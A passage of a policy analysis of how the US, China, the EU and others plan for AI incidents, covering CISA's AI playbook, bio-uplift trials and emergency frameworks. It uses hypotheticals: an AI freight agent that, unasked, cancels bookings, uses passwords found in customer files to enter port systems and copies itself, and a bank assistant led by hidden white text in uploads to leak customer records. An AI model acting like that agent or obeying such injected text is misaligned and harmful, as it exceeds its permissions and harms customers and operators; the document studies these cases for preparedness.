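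The models are also old by now. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and gained access to GPT-5 only in August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced models. Planners should not assume that the 1.4-fold estimate still holds in December 2026.

The trial also measured only how often people succeed once they try, not how many people try. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed and also persuaded twice as many people to make one, there would be 2.8 times as many successful attacks, and the FBI would have twice as many attempts to investigate. A trial of novices following known procedures also reveals little about how AI might help a skilled scientist with novel pathogens. A spring 2026 survey of AI-enabled biological tools by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological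 threats, found "steady, incremental progress", according to a notice that appears alongside the group's *Public Comment Response to RFI*.

AI developers make their own judgments about newer models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a lower risk threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel kinds. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that the kind of tests used to make this judgment would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

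These judgments are compatible with the trial, which tested earlier models and could not rule out a moderate effect. The two thresholds also correspond roughly to different strains on the plans. A model above the lower threshold might increase the number of attackers using agents that doctors already know. Above the higher one, a model might help someone create an agent that has no treatment, and the biological annex offers the least help in that case. But FEMA does not list a developer's judgment among the factors for activating the annex, so if a company announced that its model had crossed the higher threshold, HHS would have no prescribed step to take.

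### What governments have added for AI

Neither annex mentions AI in its scope, planning assumptions or activation rules. The biological annex comes closest with a remark that advances in technology can "decrease the barrier of entry" for biological weapons. Nearly all the measures the US government has added with AI in mind are meant to prevent an attack.

In 2024 DHS published a report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. President Joe Biden had requested it in an executive order. According to MeriTalk, the department's office for countering weapons of mass destruction wrote the 24-page report, finished it in April and released it in June. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes the report's warning that malign actors could gain an "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks".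 The report also found that AI developers were testing their own models for such dangers in different ways, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, said in GZERO's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat* that AI would lower barriers "for all actors, including malign actors". She also wanted to preserve AI's benefits for biology and chemistry. The recommendations she discussed included agreement among agencies about the risks, care with sensitive scientific data and legal protection for people who report problems. These measures might reveal a danger sooner, but they don't cover what a hospital or an FBI field office should do after a release. The homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, said the report provided "longer-term objectives" and a guide for later policy.

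*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, has a short section headed "Invest in Biosecurity" that focuses on companies that make DNA and other genetic material to order (*America's AI Action Plan* (2025)). These companies can check both the requested sequence and the customer before they ship anything. Hopkins explains in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* that the plan would require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that carry out both checks, and would have the government enforce the rule. The plan also calls for a way to keep malicious customers away from synthesis tools.

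These checks make sense wherever the attacker gets advice, because someone with excellent instructions still needs materials. But a funding condition applies only to institutions that take federal money. A private buyer could look for a supplier that does not screen, possibly abroad, which is one reason NTI had urged the government to promote screening internationally. An executive order of May 2025 on the safety of biological research was also a prevention measure. Two months later, in *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the White House science office to adopt strong screening rules.

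The response plans have changed less. The 2023 biological annex had only a placeholder for toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. By February 2025 FEMA had replaced the placeholder with a full document, the *Biologically Derived Toxins Addendum to the Biological Incident Annex* (2025). FEMA recorded that it made that month's update to comply with a new executive order against federal diversity programmes, a reason unrelated to AI.

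FEMA could account for AI without rewriting the annexes by adding AI developers to the contacts for a joint investigation and agreeing in advance how the FBI would request a suspect's conversations with a model. Those records might show which biological or chemical agent the suspect was working on and how far the work had got. Doctors would want this information as urgently as investigators. If the suspect had run a downloaded model on a private computer, no company would have the records, and investigators would have to find the computer to look for them.

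## The first AI exercises and the US playbook of January 2025

None of the federal plans for cyberattacks, outbreaks or chemical releases specifies what responders should ask about a compromised AI model, or whom they should call at the company that made it. CISA began working on both questions in 2024. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, had already made AI security a task for the whole government. The order dealt mostly with prevention. It required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results and directed agencies to assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure. It addressed incident response mainly as a topic for a new advisory board at DHS.

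President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, six days after CISA published its first playbook for AI incidents. The revocation did not withdraw the playbook, which CISA had presented as part of its own AI roadmap. NIST officials still used the playbook's definition of an incident at their May 2026 workshop.

### Two exercises in 2024

CISA held the first exercise on 13 June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, through its industry partnership, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC). More than 50 AI specialists took part in the four-hour exercise. CISA listed OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Amazon Web Services and several smaller firms that sell security for AI systems among the participating companies. The FBI, the NSA and the Departments of Defense and Justice also took part. Cyber agencies from Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand observed, according to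 CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*.

The exercise had three modules, in which participants talked through the compromise of an AI-enabled system. One aim was to agree on what an AI incident is. Clayton Romans, the JCDC's associate director, told CyberScoop that an incident could threaten the AI system itself or another system that an AI had created. Some of the AI companies were new to this kind of work, and Romans wanted them to use the same terms as the security firms CISA already knew.

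Romans said the exercise also helped CISA find out whom to contact at companies when an AI incident happens, and helped the companies find their contacts in government, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). This was a modest but useful result for a four-hour exercise with 50 specialists.

Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the second exercise in San Francisco that autumn. The scenario was an AI security incident aimed at the financial sector, according to Axios' *Codebook* (2025). This time CISA had a draft playbook to test. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains that the agency invited infrastructure operators that were building AI into their work. Including them was useful because a bank that uses a model may notice an attack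 before the model's developer does.

About 150 specialists took part in the two exercises. Eric Wenger of Cisco told Axios that meeting officials in person had helped companies trust them with confidential information. But both scenarios were security incidents, so participants got little practice with failures that no attacker caused, such as a model malfunctioning or an agent exceeding its limits.

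### What the playbook counts as an incident

CISA had said it would publish an "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook" at the end of 2024. It published the document on 14 January 2025 as the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. Contributors included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services.

The playbook defines an AI cybersecurity incident as an event that actually or imminently jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. It also covers other systems that the AI enables or has created, and the information on any of these systems. Because the definition includes imminent harm, a company can report an attack before it has done any damage. The phrase "without lawful authority" suits intrusions but is a poor fit for a developer's own faulty update that takes a model offline.

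CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) also excludes "risks to human life, health, property, or the environment" from its intended scope, along with fairness and ethics. Organisations should handle such risks under their own procedures. If someone tampered with a hospital's model for ranking emergency patients, the hospital could use the playbook to report the tampering but would need a separate plan to protect patients.

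CISA wrote the playbook for security analysts and incident responders at AI developers, AI service providers and organisations that adopt AI services. It is primarily for JCDC partners, but anyone can send information to the same email address.

### What CISA asks companies to share

The playbook has one checklist for attacks and another for newly found vulnerabilities. CISA also issued a combined version for responders to fill in.

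| Subject | Examples of what CISA asks for |
|---|---|
| Description | Whether this is an incident, an attempt or only suspicious activity; how confident the company is; whether it learned of the matter directly |
| Detection | How the attacker got in; network addresses, file fingerprints and times |
| System and network flaws | Known flaws that attackers are using; others that the company considers critical |
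| Affected AI | Model name, version, task and developer; training data; any agent or outside platform in use |
| Users and victims | Their sector and number; the severity of harm; outside systems the model could reach |
| Wider effects | Stolen data; disruption to business, suppliers or infrastructure |
| Mitigations | What the company has done, such as returning to an earlier version of the model |
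| Attacker | Suspected identity, tools and techniques |
| Technical data | The harmful prompt and the model's response; similarities to earlier attacks |

Much of this would appear on any cyber incident form. The main addition is the questions about the model. An ordinary form might record which server an attacker entered but not which version of the model was running on it, and without the version, a developer might not be able to reproduce the attack. The list of outside systems the model could reach would also help responders find damage an agent had done elsewhere.

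CISA tells partners to share information "early and often" and accepts incomplete reports. With the checklist, an analyst can report a suspicion and label it as one. This is an advantage of a voluntary scheme, because a company with a legal duty to report may wait until its lawyers are sure the duty applies.

### A bank's report, from first sign to advisory

Suppose a bank's AI assistant reads the documents that loan applicants upload and looks up their accounts. An analyst notices that the assistant has been requesting the records of people who never applied for a loan. The requests follow uploads from three new accounts. In each uploaded file, the analyst finds instructions in white text on a white background for the assistant to fetch the records and include them in its reply.

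The bank first follows its own incident plan, disconnecting the assistant from the customer database and saving the files and logs. Then it emails the JCDC the hidden text, the assistant's replies, the model's version, the name of the outside platform that runs the assistant and an estimate of how many customers are affected. The bank doesn't know who the attacker is, so it leaves that part blank. It adds a marking from the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely recipients may share information.

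CISA's staff triage the report, then check it, remove details that would identify the bank and add what they know from elsewhere. Suppose an insurer using the same platform reported strange replies a week earlier, thinking they were a glitch. With both reports, the analysts suspect the platform. They open a channel with the two victims, the platform's maker and the model's developer.

The platform's maker finds that its software passes hidden text to the model without checking it. The developer searches its records for the same text and finds four more victims, whom CISA notifies. Once the maker has a fix, CISA publishes an advisory describing the warning signs and the fix, so other companies can look for the attack in their own systems.

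The case goes well because everyone cooperates. The insurer could have chosen not to report its glitch, which would have left CISA with a single report that had no obvious link to the platform. The maker could also have declined to join the channel, because the playbook gives CISA no power to make it take part or fix its software.

### Legal protection for those who share

A bank that sends such a report gives the government evidence of its own weakness. The playbook relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to protect the bank. The act lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with the government despite other laws that might forbid it. Regulators may not use the shared information in enforcement against the company, members of the public can't obtain it through freedom of information requests, and the company keeps any legal privilege and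 its rights in proprietary information.

The act also protects companies from lawsuits over information they share through a process that DHS must operate. A careful lawyer would want to confirm that emailing a JCDC contact counts as using that process.

The protection covers only information that meets the act's definitions, and the act has no separate category for AI. In the bank's case, the hidden text and the attacker's network addresses would probably qualify. The developer's explanation of why the model followed the hidden text might not qualify, although other developers could learn the most from it. Less of the useful evidence would be protected in a control incident, because there is no attacker and much of that evidence concerns the model's behaviour.

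### Where the playbook fits among the plans

The playbook deals mainly with AI as a target, one of the four roles AI can play in an incident. A victim can name an attacker's AI tools on the checklist, but the definition excludes an attack that uses AI against an ordinary network unless it also endangers an AI system or something that depends on one. The definition also excludes most AI failures that don't involve an intruder. An incident in which an AI agent enters somebody else's system might qualify if that system used AI, though the questions about the attacker would make little sense.

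A company can send CISA information at any time, without anyone having to activate the playbook. CISA decides from what it receives whether to move from routine sharing to "enhanced coordination", and it has no numerical threshold for that decision.

Under enhanced coordination, CISA lists eight kinds of action, including notifying victims, exposing attackers' methods and working with partners against the servers that attackers use. The playbook therefore covers part of incident response as well as reporting. But it creates no duties or powers, so CISA and its partners must act under their existing authority. The playbook also leaves each company to decide when to shut down a model and how to restore service.

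CISA's playbook excludes risks to life and property, which account for most of what would make an AI incident a catastrophe. The exclusion is reasonable because cyber specialists wrote the document, and they should not be deciding how to evacuate a town. But CISA refers these risks to the organisation's "own applicable process", and the organisation may not have one for an AI system.

### What the AI Action Plan asked for

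In July 2025, six months after the playbook appeared, the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which has a section on federal capacity for AI incident response. The section's stated purpose is to keep the effects on critical services small "if systems fail". This is broader than the playbook's scope because it includes failures without an attacker. The plan calls its measures "recommended policy actions" and sets no deadlines for the ones on incident response.

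It asks NIST to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that standards, response frameworks and "fly-away kits" (the equipment that response teams carry to a victim's site) take account of AI. NIST has made visible progress on the guidance through its 2026 workshop and the practices for AI agents that it published with NSA and CISA in October 2026.

Another action calls for revising CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks*, which set out procedures for federal civilian agencies and are separate from the JCDC playbook. The revised version should cover AI systems and require each agency's chief information security officer to consult its chief AI officer, its privacy officials and NIST's AI centre. Each agency should then update its own playbooks. The consultation rule could make a practical difference, because in the bank's case somebody who understood the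 model would have been useful within the first hour. It is unclear whether CISA has made the revision.

The plan also calls for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by DHS. Most existing centres of this kind serve one industry, such as banking or water. An AI centre could notice that a bank and a hospital use the same model, which analysts in either industry might miss. It is also unclear whether DHS has opened the centre. Until it does, the JCDC has to do much of that work.

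DHS has done more to carry out a request to give companies guidance on AI-specific threats. The trade news site Cybersecurity Dive understood this request to include hackers' use of AI, and on that reading a CISA alert of 30 November 2026 helps to fulfil it. According to *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), the alert concerned toolkits such as PentAGI and HexStrike that let AI agents carry out much of an intrusion. CISA found that the toolkits speed up familiar attacks and spread them to more victims. The day after the alert, FBI director Kash Patel promoted Countershift, the bureau's six-step approach to resilience, which is partly meant to speed up reporting.

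If CISA is right about the toolkits, companies need few new defensive techniques, but CISA will have more reports to read.

### Fewer staff and a law about to expire

CISA had about 3,400 federal employees when it published the playbook, according to Axios. Its director, Jen Easterly, and other senior officials left six days later, when the administration changed. By mid-2025, roughly a third of the workforce had left through buyouts, resignations and dismissals.

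The loss matters because people carry out every step the playbook promises after a report arrives. An automated system can log the bank's email, but an analyst has to notice that the insurer's "glitch" resembles the bank's problem. Some of the trust Wenger described was in particular officials, and it was lost with those who have left. Alex Levinson, Scale AI's head of security, told Axios that the company would keep sharing information with its JCDC partners even if the government dismantled the programme. That would preserve the exchange between companies, but somebody would still have to notify victims who belong to no such group.

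Geller reported that CISA was absent from the White House AI task force, so AI companies may also be less sure whom to call. A developer that had dealt mainly with the task force might send its first warning there, and a weak early sign like the insurer's might never reach CISA's analysts.

The sharing law has been even less stable. It was set to expire on 30 September 2025, and Congress has let it lapse twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). In early December 2026 it was in force only under a stopgap that ran until 11 December. Banks, utilities and other industries wanted Congress to use the annual defence bill to extend it through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). A long-term renewal was stuck in the Senate,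 where Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insisted that it include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

If the act lapsed, it would still protect information that companies had already shared, but not new reports. If the bank found the hidden text on 12 December and Congress had not acted, its analyst could still fill in the checklist and send it to the same address. But the bank's lawyers would first have to decide whether other laws allowed the disclosure and whether customers could sue over it. Meanwhile, the attacker could try the same file on another bank.

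## China's 2025 emergency plan and what other governments have written

China's general emergency plan mentions AI, though only in a single phrase, while US planners left AI out of their general plans and covered it in separate guidance. The Central Committee of the Communist Party of China (CPC) and the State Council, China's central government, jointly published the National Emergency Response Plan (*国家突发事件总体应急预案*) on 25 February 2025. It replaces a 2005 plan and covers emergencies of every kind, and ministries and local governments write more detailed plans under it.

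A clause on monitoring requires officials to watch more than twenty subjects, including earthquakes, infectious diseases and unusual financial movements, for early signs of an emergency. The list ends with "network data security, artificial intelligence security". Officials who find such signs should propose warnings and other measures.

A different clause defines an emergency as a sudden event that causes or could cause serious harm to society and needs an emergency response. Emergencies fall into four types: natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents, and public security incidents such as terrorism. Cybersecurity incidents count as accidents, alongside fires and nuclear accidents. AI incidents are not among the examples, but the examples are not exhaustive, so an AI incident could still qualify, though only through the harm it caused.

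### Who would lead in China

The type of emergency determines which body leads the response, but no body has the lead for AI. The National Health Commission handles health emergencies, the Ministry of Emergency Management handles natural disasters and workplace accidents, and the Central Cyberspace Affairs Office coordinates the response to cyber, data and information security incidents.

Suppose hundreds of haulage firms book freight with the same AI agent, made by a foreign company. Without being told to, the agent starts cancelling bookings, then finds passwords in its customers' files and uses them to log in to several ports' computers. Within hours, lorries are queuing for miles. In China, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Office would probably coordinate the response because the agent had entered other organisations' systems, while transport officials dealt with the queues. If the agent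 had also moved a crane and injured a docker, the Ministry of Emergency Management would have a claim to lead as well.

China has a way to settle such a dispute. For the gravest emergencies, the Party leadership and the State Council (China's cabinet) can set up a national command body with members from the Party, the government and the military, even after the emergency has begun. Every team at the scene must follow the on-site command. The US cyber plan has no equivalent, since nobody commands a Cyber Unified Coordination Group.

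The general plan leaves the conditions for activating a national response to each ministry's specialised plans. But two of its rules would help when officials are unsure how serious an AI incident is. The first requires local authorities to immediately report an event that might grow into a major emergency, even if it doesn't yet meet the grading standards. An official who saw the agent enter a third port would therefore have good grounds to report it before counting the damage. The second says that officials should raise the level of response "decisively" for extreme events that are improbable but very dangerous.

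The steps in the plan come from older kinds of emergency. Authorities can close off areas, requisition property, and suspend work, production and transport. They might be able to use these powers to make a data centre stop running an AI agent, but the plan doesn't explain how to find every copy of an AI system, cut off its access or restart it safely. The plan is stronger on handling the consequences of a catastrophe. Ministries must prepare to keep power and communications working in extreme conditions, and the armed forces' emergency units are part of the response.

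Calling this a plan for AI emergencies therefore overstates it. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the Australian charity Good Ancestors, does this when it describes China as the only country with a national-level plan for responding to an AI crisis. AI's inclusion in the monitoring clause is also weak evidence that anyone expects a catastrophe, because the same list includes plant pests and food safety. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless takes the clause as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. Better evidence came two months after the plan, when President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership, that China should establish systems for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response"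 for AI.

### The four phases for AI services

The steps that the general plan lacks are partly in a set of guidelines for companies. China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, known as TC260, issued them in September 2025 for providers of generative AI services, such as chatbots and image generators. The guidelines follow the same four phases as China's main emergency law, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), which has a chapter on each:

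1. **Prevention and preparedness.** The provider writes its plans and invests in its response before anything goes wrong.
2. **Monitoring and early warning.** It watches continuously for trouble. TC260 recommends automated, real-time monitoring of what users put into a model and what comes out.
3. **Response and rescue.** It acts quickly to deal with the incident.
4. **Recovery and reconstruction.** It assesses how well its response worked.

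According to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), TC260 sorts incidents into ten categories, including content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks, and grades them on four levels. Zhang and colleagues add that the guidelines cover both AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with AI models.

Under the draft guidelines that TC260 put out for comment in December 2024, a provider's response team assesses the incident and then activates the relevant plan, according to Digital Policy Alert's *consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency response*. The guidelines are therefore a playbook for companies, while the national plan is for officials. In the freight case, the agent's maker could follow all four phases and still not know which ministry would take over if it failed to stop the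 agent. A foreign maker might not follow the guidelines at all.

One advantage of the Chinese arrangement is that a single institution is involved in most of it. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Office also operates as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. TC260 and CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, both work under the CAC. Officials coordinating the response to an emergency at a Chinese AI company would therefore belong to the institution that regulates the company. CISA has no comparable authority over US developers.

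These bodies got some practice in early 2026, after Chinese companies and local governments had quickly adopted an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw. CNCERT warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete a user's emails or important business data. Regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned firms, and a state-backed industry alliance told organisations to monitor such agents in real time and shut them down if they behaved abnormally. Zhang and colleagues describe these measures as similar to parts of an emergency response, though they were mostly precautions. The authorities could also tell their own agencies what to do, whereas a private company that depended on the agent might have been slower to switch it off.

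### Whether Chinese documents name loss of control

The national plan does not mention loss of human control over AI, but both versions of the *AI Safety Governance Framework* cover it. TC260 and CNCERT published this non-binding document in September 2024 and updated it a year later. According to Zhang and colleagues, the update also makes preventing loss of control a principle of governance and calls for more agreement on how to respond to it jointly.

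The update also uses the phrase in another sense when it warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that dangerous knowledge could reach people who should not have it. An AI system can spread such knowledge while doing exactly what its users ask. Responders would need to find those users, whereas if an AI system escaped its operator, they would need to find the machines it was running on.

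*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports that Chinese literature had no established definition of loss of control for AI. It distinguishes cases where a system no longer operates according to its rules or people's wishes from cases where people can no longer manage the system. The freight agent meets the first description by the time it enters the ports, but meets the second only if its maker tries to stop it and fails. Officials writing an activation threshold would have to choose between the two, and the first would activate the plan much earlier and more often.

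Chinese standards have also come close to requiring tests for these dangers. A February 2024 draft of the security requirements for generative AI called for providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that copies itself, writes malicious software or helps make biological or chemical weapons. The standard that followed in April 2025 covers 31 categories of risk, mainly in content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and the reliability of services. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to add tests for catastrophic risk.

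### Measures proposed for each phase

Those tests are part of a larger set of proposals by Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities. The proposals mainly address emergencies in which an attacker uses AI to build a weapon of mass destruction, or in which an AI system escapes control, acquires resources and copies itself.

For prevention, they want each company to adopt a frontier safety policy that specifies in advance which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards the company will add if a model acquires them. The policy should cover several thresholds that the company's current model has not yet reached. Developers should also share threat information with each other, agree on standard tests and set up dedicated channels to the government.

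For monitoring, they propose regular tests of dangerous capabilities, including trials that compare what people can do with and without a model, like the 2025 trial with biology novices. Companies would watch for suspicious user requests. Firms that rent out computing power would work with the authorities to look for AI systems copying themselves, since an escaped system needs computers to run on.

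To respond, developers would fix what they could, report the incident and restrict access to the model for both their own staff and the public. Developers could also call on outside experts vetted in advance, and computing providers could cut off the hardware that a spreading system needs. As a precedent for restricting access, the researchers cite February 2024, when Google paused its Gemini model's ability to generate images of people. But Google controlled the whole service and wanted to pause it, and the model did not resist. The freight agent's maker would find this harder if the agent had already started copies on the ports' computers.

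For recovery, they recommend updating safety policies, rehearsing past incidents and near misses, and holding "blameless" reviews, in which investigators look for causes without punishing anyone. Engineers are more likely to admit a mistake if they won't lose their jobs over it. Blameless reviews conflict with the national plan, which makes the findings of an official investigation into a very serious emergency a basis for holding people responsible. A company could hold its own blameless review first, but its staff would know that an official investigation might follow.

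The proposals are most detailed for prevention and monitoring. The researchers compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes and say they are less interested in fire escapes. They acknowledge that safety policies do little for response and recovery. Those are the main purpose of a contingency plan, but the researchers' measures for that phase leave open who in government could order a developer or a data centre to act.

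Their thresholds help with a problem all AI plans share, which is that no instrument shows when to activate them. A test can show that a model can copy itself to another computer, and a regulator can tie a safeguard to that result. This is closer to a flood gauge than anything in the national plan. But the test measures what a model could do, so it would justify tighter security at a company long before an incident, and officials would still need another way to recognise that one had begun.

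Zhang and colleagues would use China's registration system to make companies comply. Providers of public AI services that could influence public opinion already have to register their models and pass a security assessment. Regulators could refuse registration to a company that had no safety policy or whose model failed the new tests. The researchers favour compulsion because voluntary promises have a poor record. Twenty companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but by December 2025 eight had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories. Registration would reach those companies only when they offered a model to the public, so it could miss an incident inside a laboratory before release.

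### The European Union

The provisions of the European Union's detailed plan for cyber crises do not mention AI. National governments adopted the plan, the Council of the European Union's *EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025), in June 2025 to replace a 2017 version. The blueprint is a recommendation, so it does not bind them.

The blueprint defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or digital services. An incident is large-scale if it exceeds one country's capacity to respond or has a significant impact on at least two countries. A cyber crisis is a large-scale incident that keeps the EU's internal market from working properly or seriously endangers public safety in several countries. None of these definitions requires an attacker. If the freight agent disrupted ports in Belgium and the Netherlands, that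 would be a large-scale incident, whatever caused the agent to act. The definitions would not cover an AI model teaching someone to grow a pathogen, because no data or service would be compromised.

Three groups can be activated, each at a different level, and each decision belongs to a different body:

| Level | Who acts | Who activates | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | The CSIRTs network, which links national computer incident response teams | The network itself | Finds the cause, shares technical information, suggests fixes |
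| Operational | EU-CyCLONe, which links national cyber crisis authorities | The network itself | Assesses the impact, proposes measures, briefs political leaders |
| Political | The Council, through its Integrated Political Crisis Response | Normally the country that holds the Council's rotating presidency | Coordinates governments, holds crisis meetings, considers diplomatic measures |

The technical network advises EU-CyCLONe on whether an incident may be large-scale, but neither has to wait for the other. National governments remain mainly responsible for the response on their own territory. They can ask for help from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private security firms. That help should arrive within 24 hours. An AI agent could do a lot in that time, but the limit is firmer than any in the US draft plan for the same stage.

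The Council wants EU bodies and governments to prepare for a crisis in which the internet and telephone networks fail, and to agree on a common set of secure communication tools by the end of 2027.

The EU's strongest power over the source of an AI incident comes from the AI Act, not the blueprint. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on the most capable general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, require safeguards and impose fines. As a last resort, it can have the provider restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, according to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commission's AI Office does much of this work, with advice from a scientific panel.

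These are supervisory powers, and the Commission's account of them includes no emergency procedure. The blueprint doesn't list the AI Office among the bodies involved in a cyber crisis, although the Commission as a whole has several roles. In the freight case, EU-CyCLONe might learn by lunchtime that one company's model was behind the disruption, but the officials with power over the model would work elsewhere. They would need to know what evidence was enough to restrict it and who could approve the decision that afternoon. Withdrawing the model from the European market would not necessarily stop copies already running on the ports' computers.

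The Commission has planned more concretely for a failure in which an AI system still works but its users lose access to it. Most of the strongest models come from outside the EU, and the Commission worries that European organisations will depend on systems "that others can suddenly switch off". It therefore promised guidance, due in the last quarter of 2026, on giving European organisations access to AI with advanced cyber abilities. The guidance should include contingency measures in case a company or a foreign government restricts or withdraws that access.

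### Australia, Britain and Japan

Australia's government promised in its National AI Plan of December 2025 to prepare for "any potential AI-related incident" and to handle such incidents within its existing crisis framework. It was still working out how AI harms fit into that framework, which assigns each kind of hazard to a minister and a department. Where an AI incident fits therefore determines who leads the response. According to the Open Forum article, the minister for cybersecurity is responsible for cyber incidents, and Home Affairs officials coordinate the work under a national plan for cyber responses.

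Grundy and Sadler argue that cyber responders would handle AI incidents by default, and that they would be the wrong people with the wrong playbook. Australia, like the US, defines a cyber incident by harm to systems or data. Grundy and Sadler's two examples of AI incidents outside this definition are an AI system that coaches people in making biological weapons and a model that escapes its operator and copies itself.

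The biological example is less persuasive, because health officials would lead once people fell ill, as they would in the United States. A separate AI plan would help mainly before the attack, by giving the developer somebody to warn. The self-copying model is a better argument for a new plan. It might break into computers to spread, which would also make it a cyber incident, but it could also rent them with money it had earned, without compromising any system.

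Grundy and Sadler want Australia to list AI incidents as a hazard and write a crisis plan for them. Much of the preparation would involve introducing AI developers, data centre operators and safety researchers to Australia's National Coordination Mechanism, which brings officials and companies together in a crisis. These groups are mostly unfamiliar with it. The plan would also set out options, such as restricting access to a model, returning to an earlier version or isolating the affected systems, and who can authorise each one. Officials would need to know in advance what else would stop working if they used each option. For example, pausing the freight agent would protect the ports but might leave a hospital without its deliveries.

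They also want the government to check that it can get information from frontier AI companies and step in during an emergency, because Australia's infrastructure security law does not treat the computing and operation of frontier AI as a distinct source of risk. They add that Australian officials would need working contacts overseas, especially in the United States, because the developer is likely to be abroad. A domestic plan would be of limited use if officials could not reach the only people able to stop the agent.

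Britain assigns each emergency to a lead department, and ministers meet in the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms (COBR) when several departments have to act together. The 2023 National Risk Register classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that builds up over time. That label fits gradual harms such as disinformation better than the freight agent, which causes its damage in a morning. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, and the European Commission cites the institute's estimate that the length of cyber tasks these models can complete without help has been doubling over a period of months.

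Chatham House, a London think tank, proposes giving AI safety institutes like those in Britain and Japan a formal role in crises. These institutes already test models together and have agreements with developers that give them access other public bodies lack. But politicians would have to decide how an institute's authority relates to that of existing agencies, or a country could end up with one more body claiming to be in charge. Chatham House also suggests building on the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of wealthy democracies began under Japan's presidency in 2023. Companies report on their safety practices through it, and governments could extend it to agree on the minimum information a company should share in a crisis.

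### Alerts and agreements between governments

When an AI incident crosses borders, governments need to warn each other quickly. If the freight agent appeared first in Canada, a message to France that evening might let French ports change their passwords before morning. But an alert doesn't give the recipient any power over a foreign company's model. Without an earlier agreement, governments would have to negotiate any joint action during the emergency.

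Chatham House proposes that governments do that negotiation beforehand by drafting "off-the-shelf" agreements, which would stay unsigned until a crisis created the political will to sign them. Each draft would settle the main obligations, the wording and, in general terms, how to check compliance. It would be divided into modules so that states could choose the parts that fitted the emergency, and it would rely on existing enforcement bodies where possible. Governments could postpone the hardest questions, such as who pays and how much sovereignty to give up, until they decided whether to bring the agreement into force.

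The think tank's precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigeration and air conditioning. The United States had led the drafting of a text years before there was enough political support to adopt it. The case shows that drafting a text early can save time once that support exists. It is less reassuring as a guide to emergencies, because countries had years to accept the idea and the phase-down is gradual. A draft agreement on AI-enabled biological weapons might be ready to sign within days of an attack, but it would only help to prevent later attacks.

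Other proposals from Chatham House could be put in place faster because they don't need a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. Allied countries' AI safety institutes could form rapid-response teams, much as health experts from several countries work together during an outbreak. Governments could also give themselves domestic emergency powers that activate automatically under preset conditions. These would include the power to demand data and temporarily limit a company's operations, subject to the courts. Officials would not have to debate whether to activate the powers during a crisis, but they would have to define the conditions precisely enough that a false alarm did not shut down a service people depended on.

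Such arrangements are easiest between allies, which already share intelligence, but the danger of misunderstanding is greater between rivals. If the agent that entered Chinese ports came from an American company, officials in Beijing might reasonably suspect an attack, and American officials would need a quick way to share what they knew. Chatham House points to the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban missile crisis as a model for such emergency contacts.

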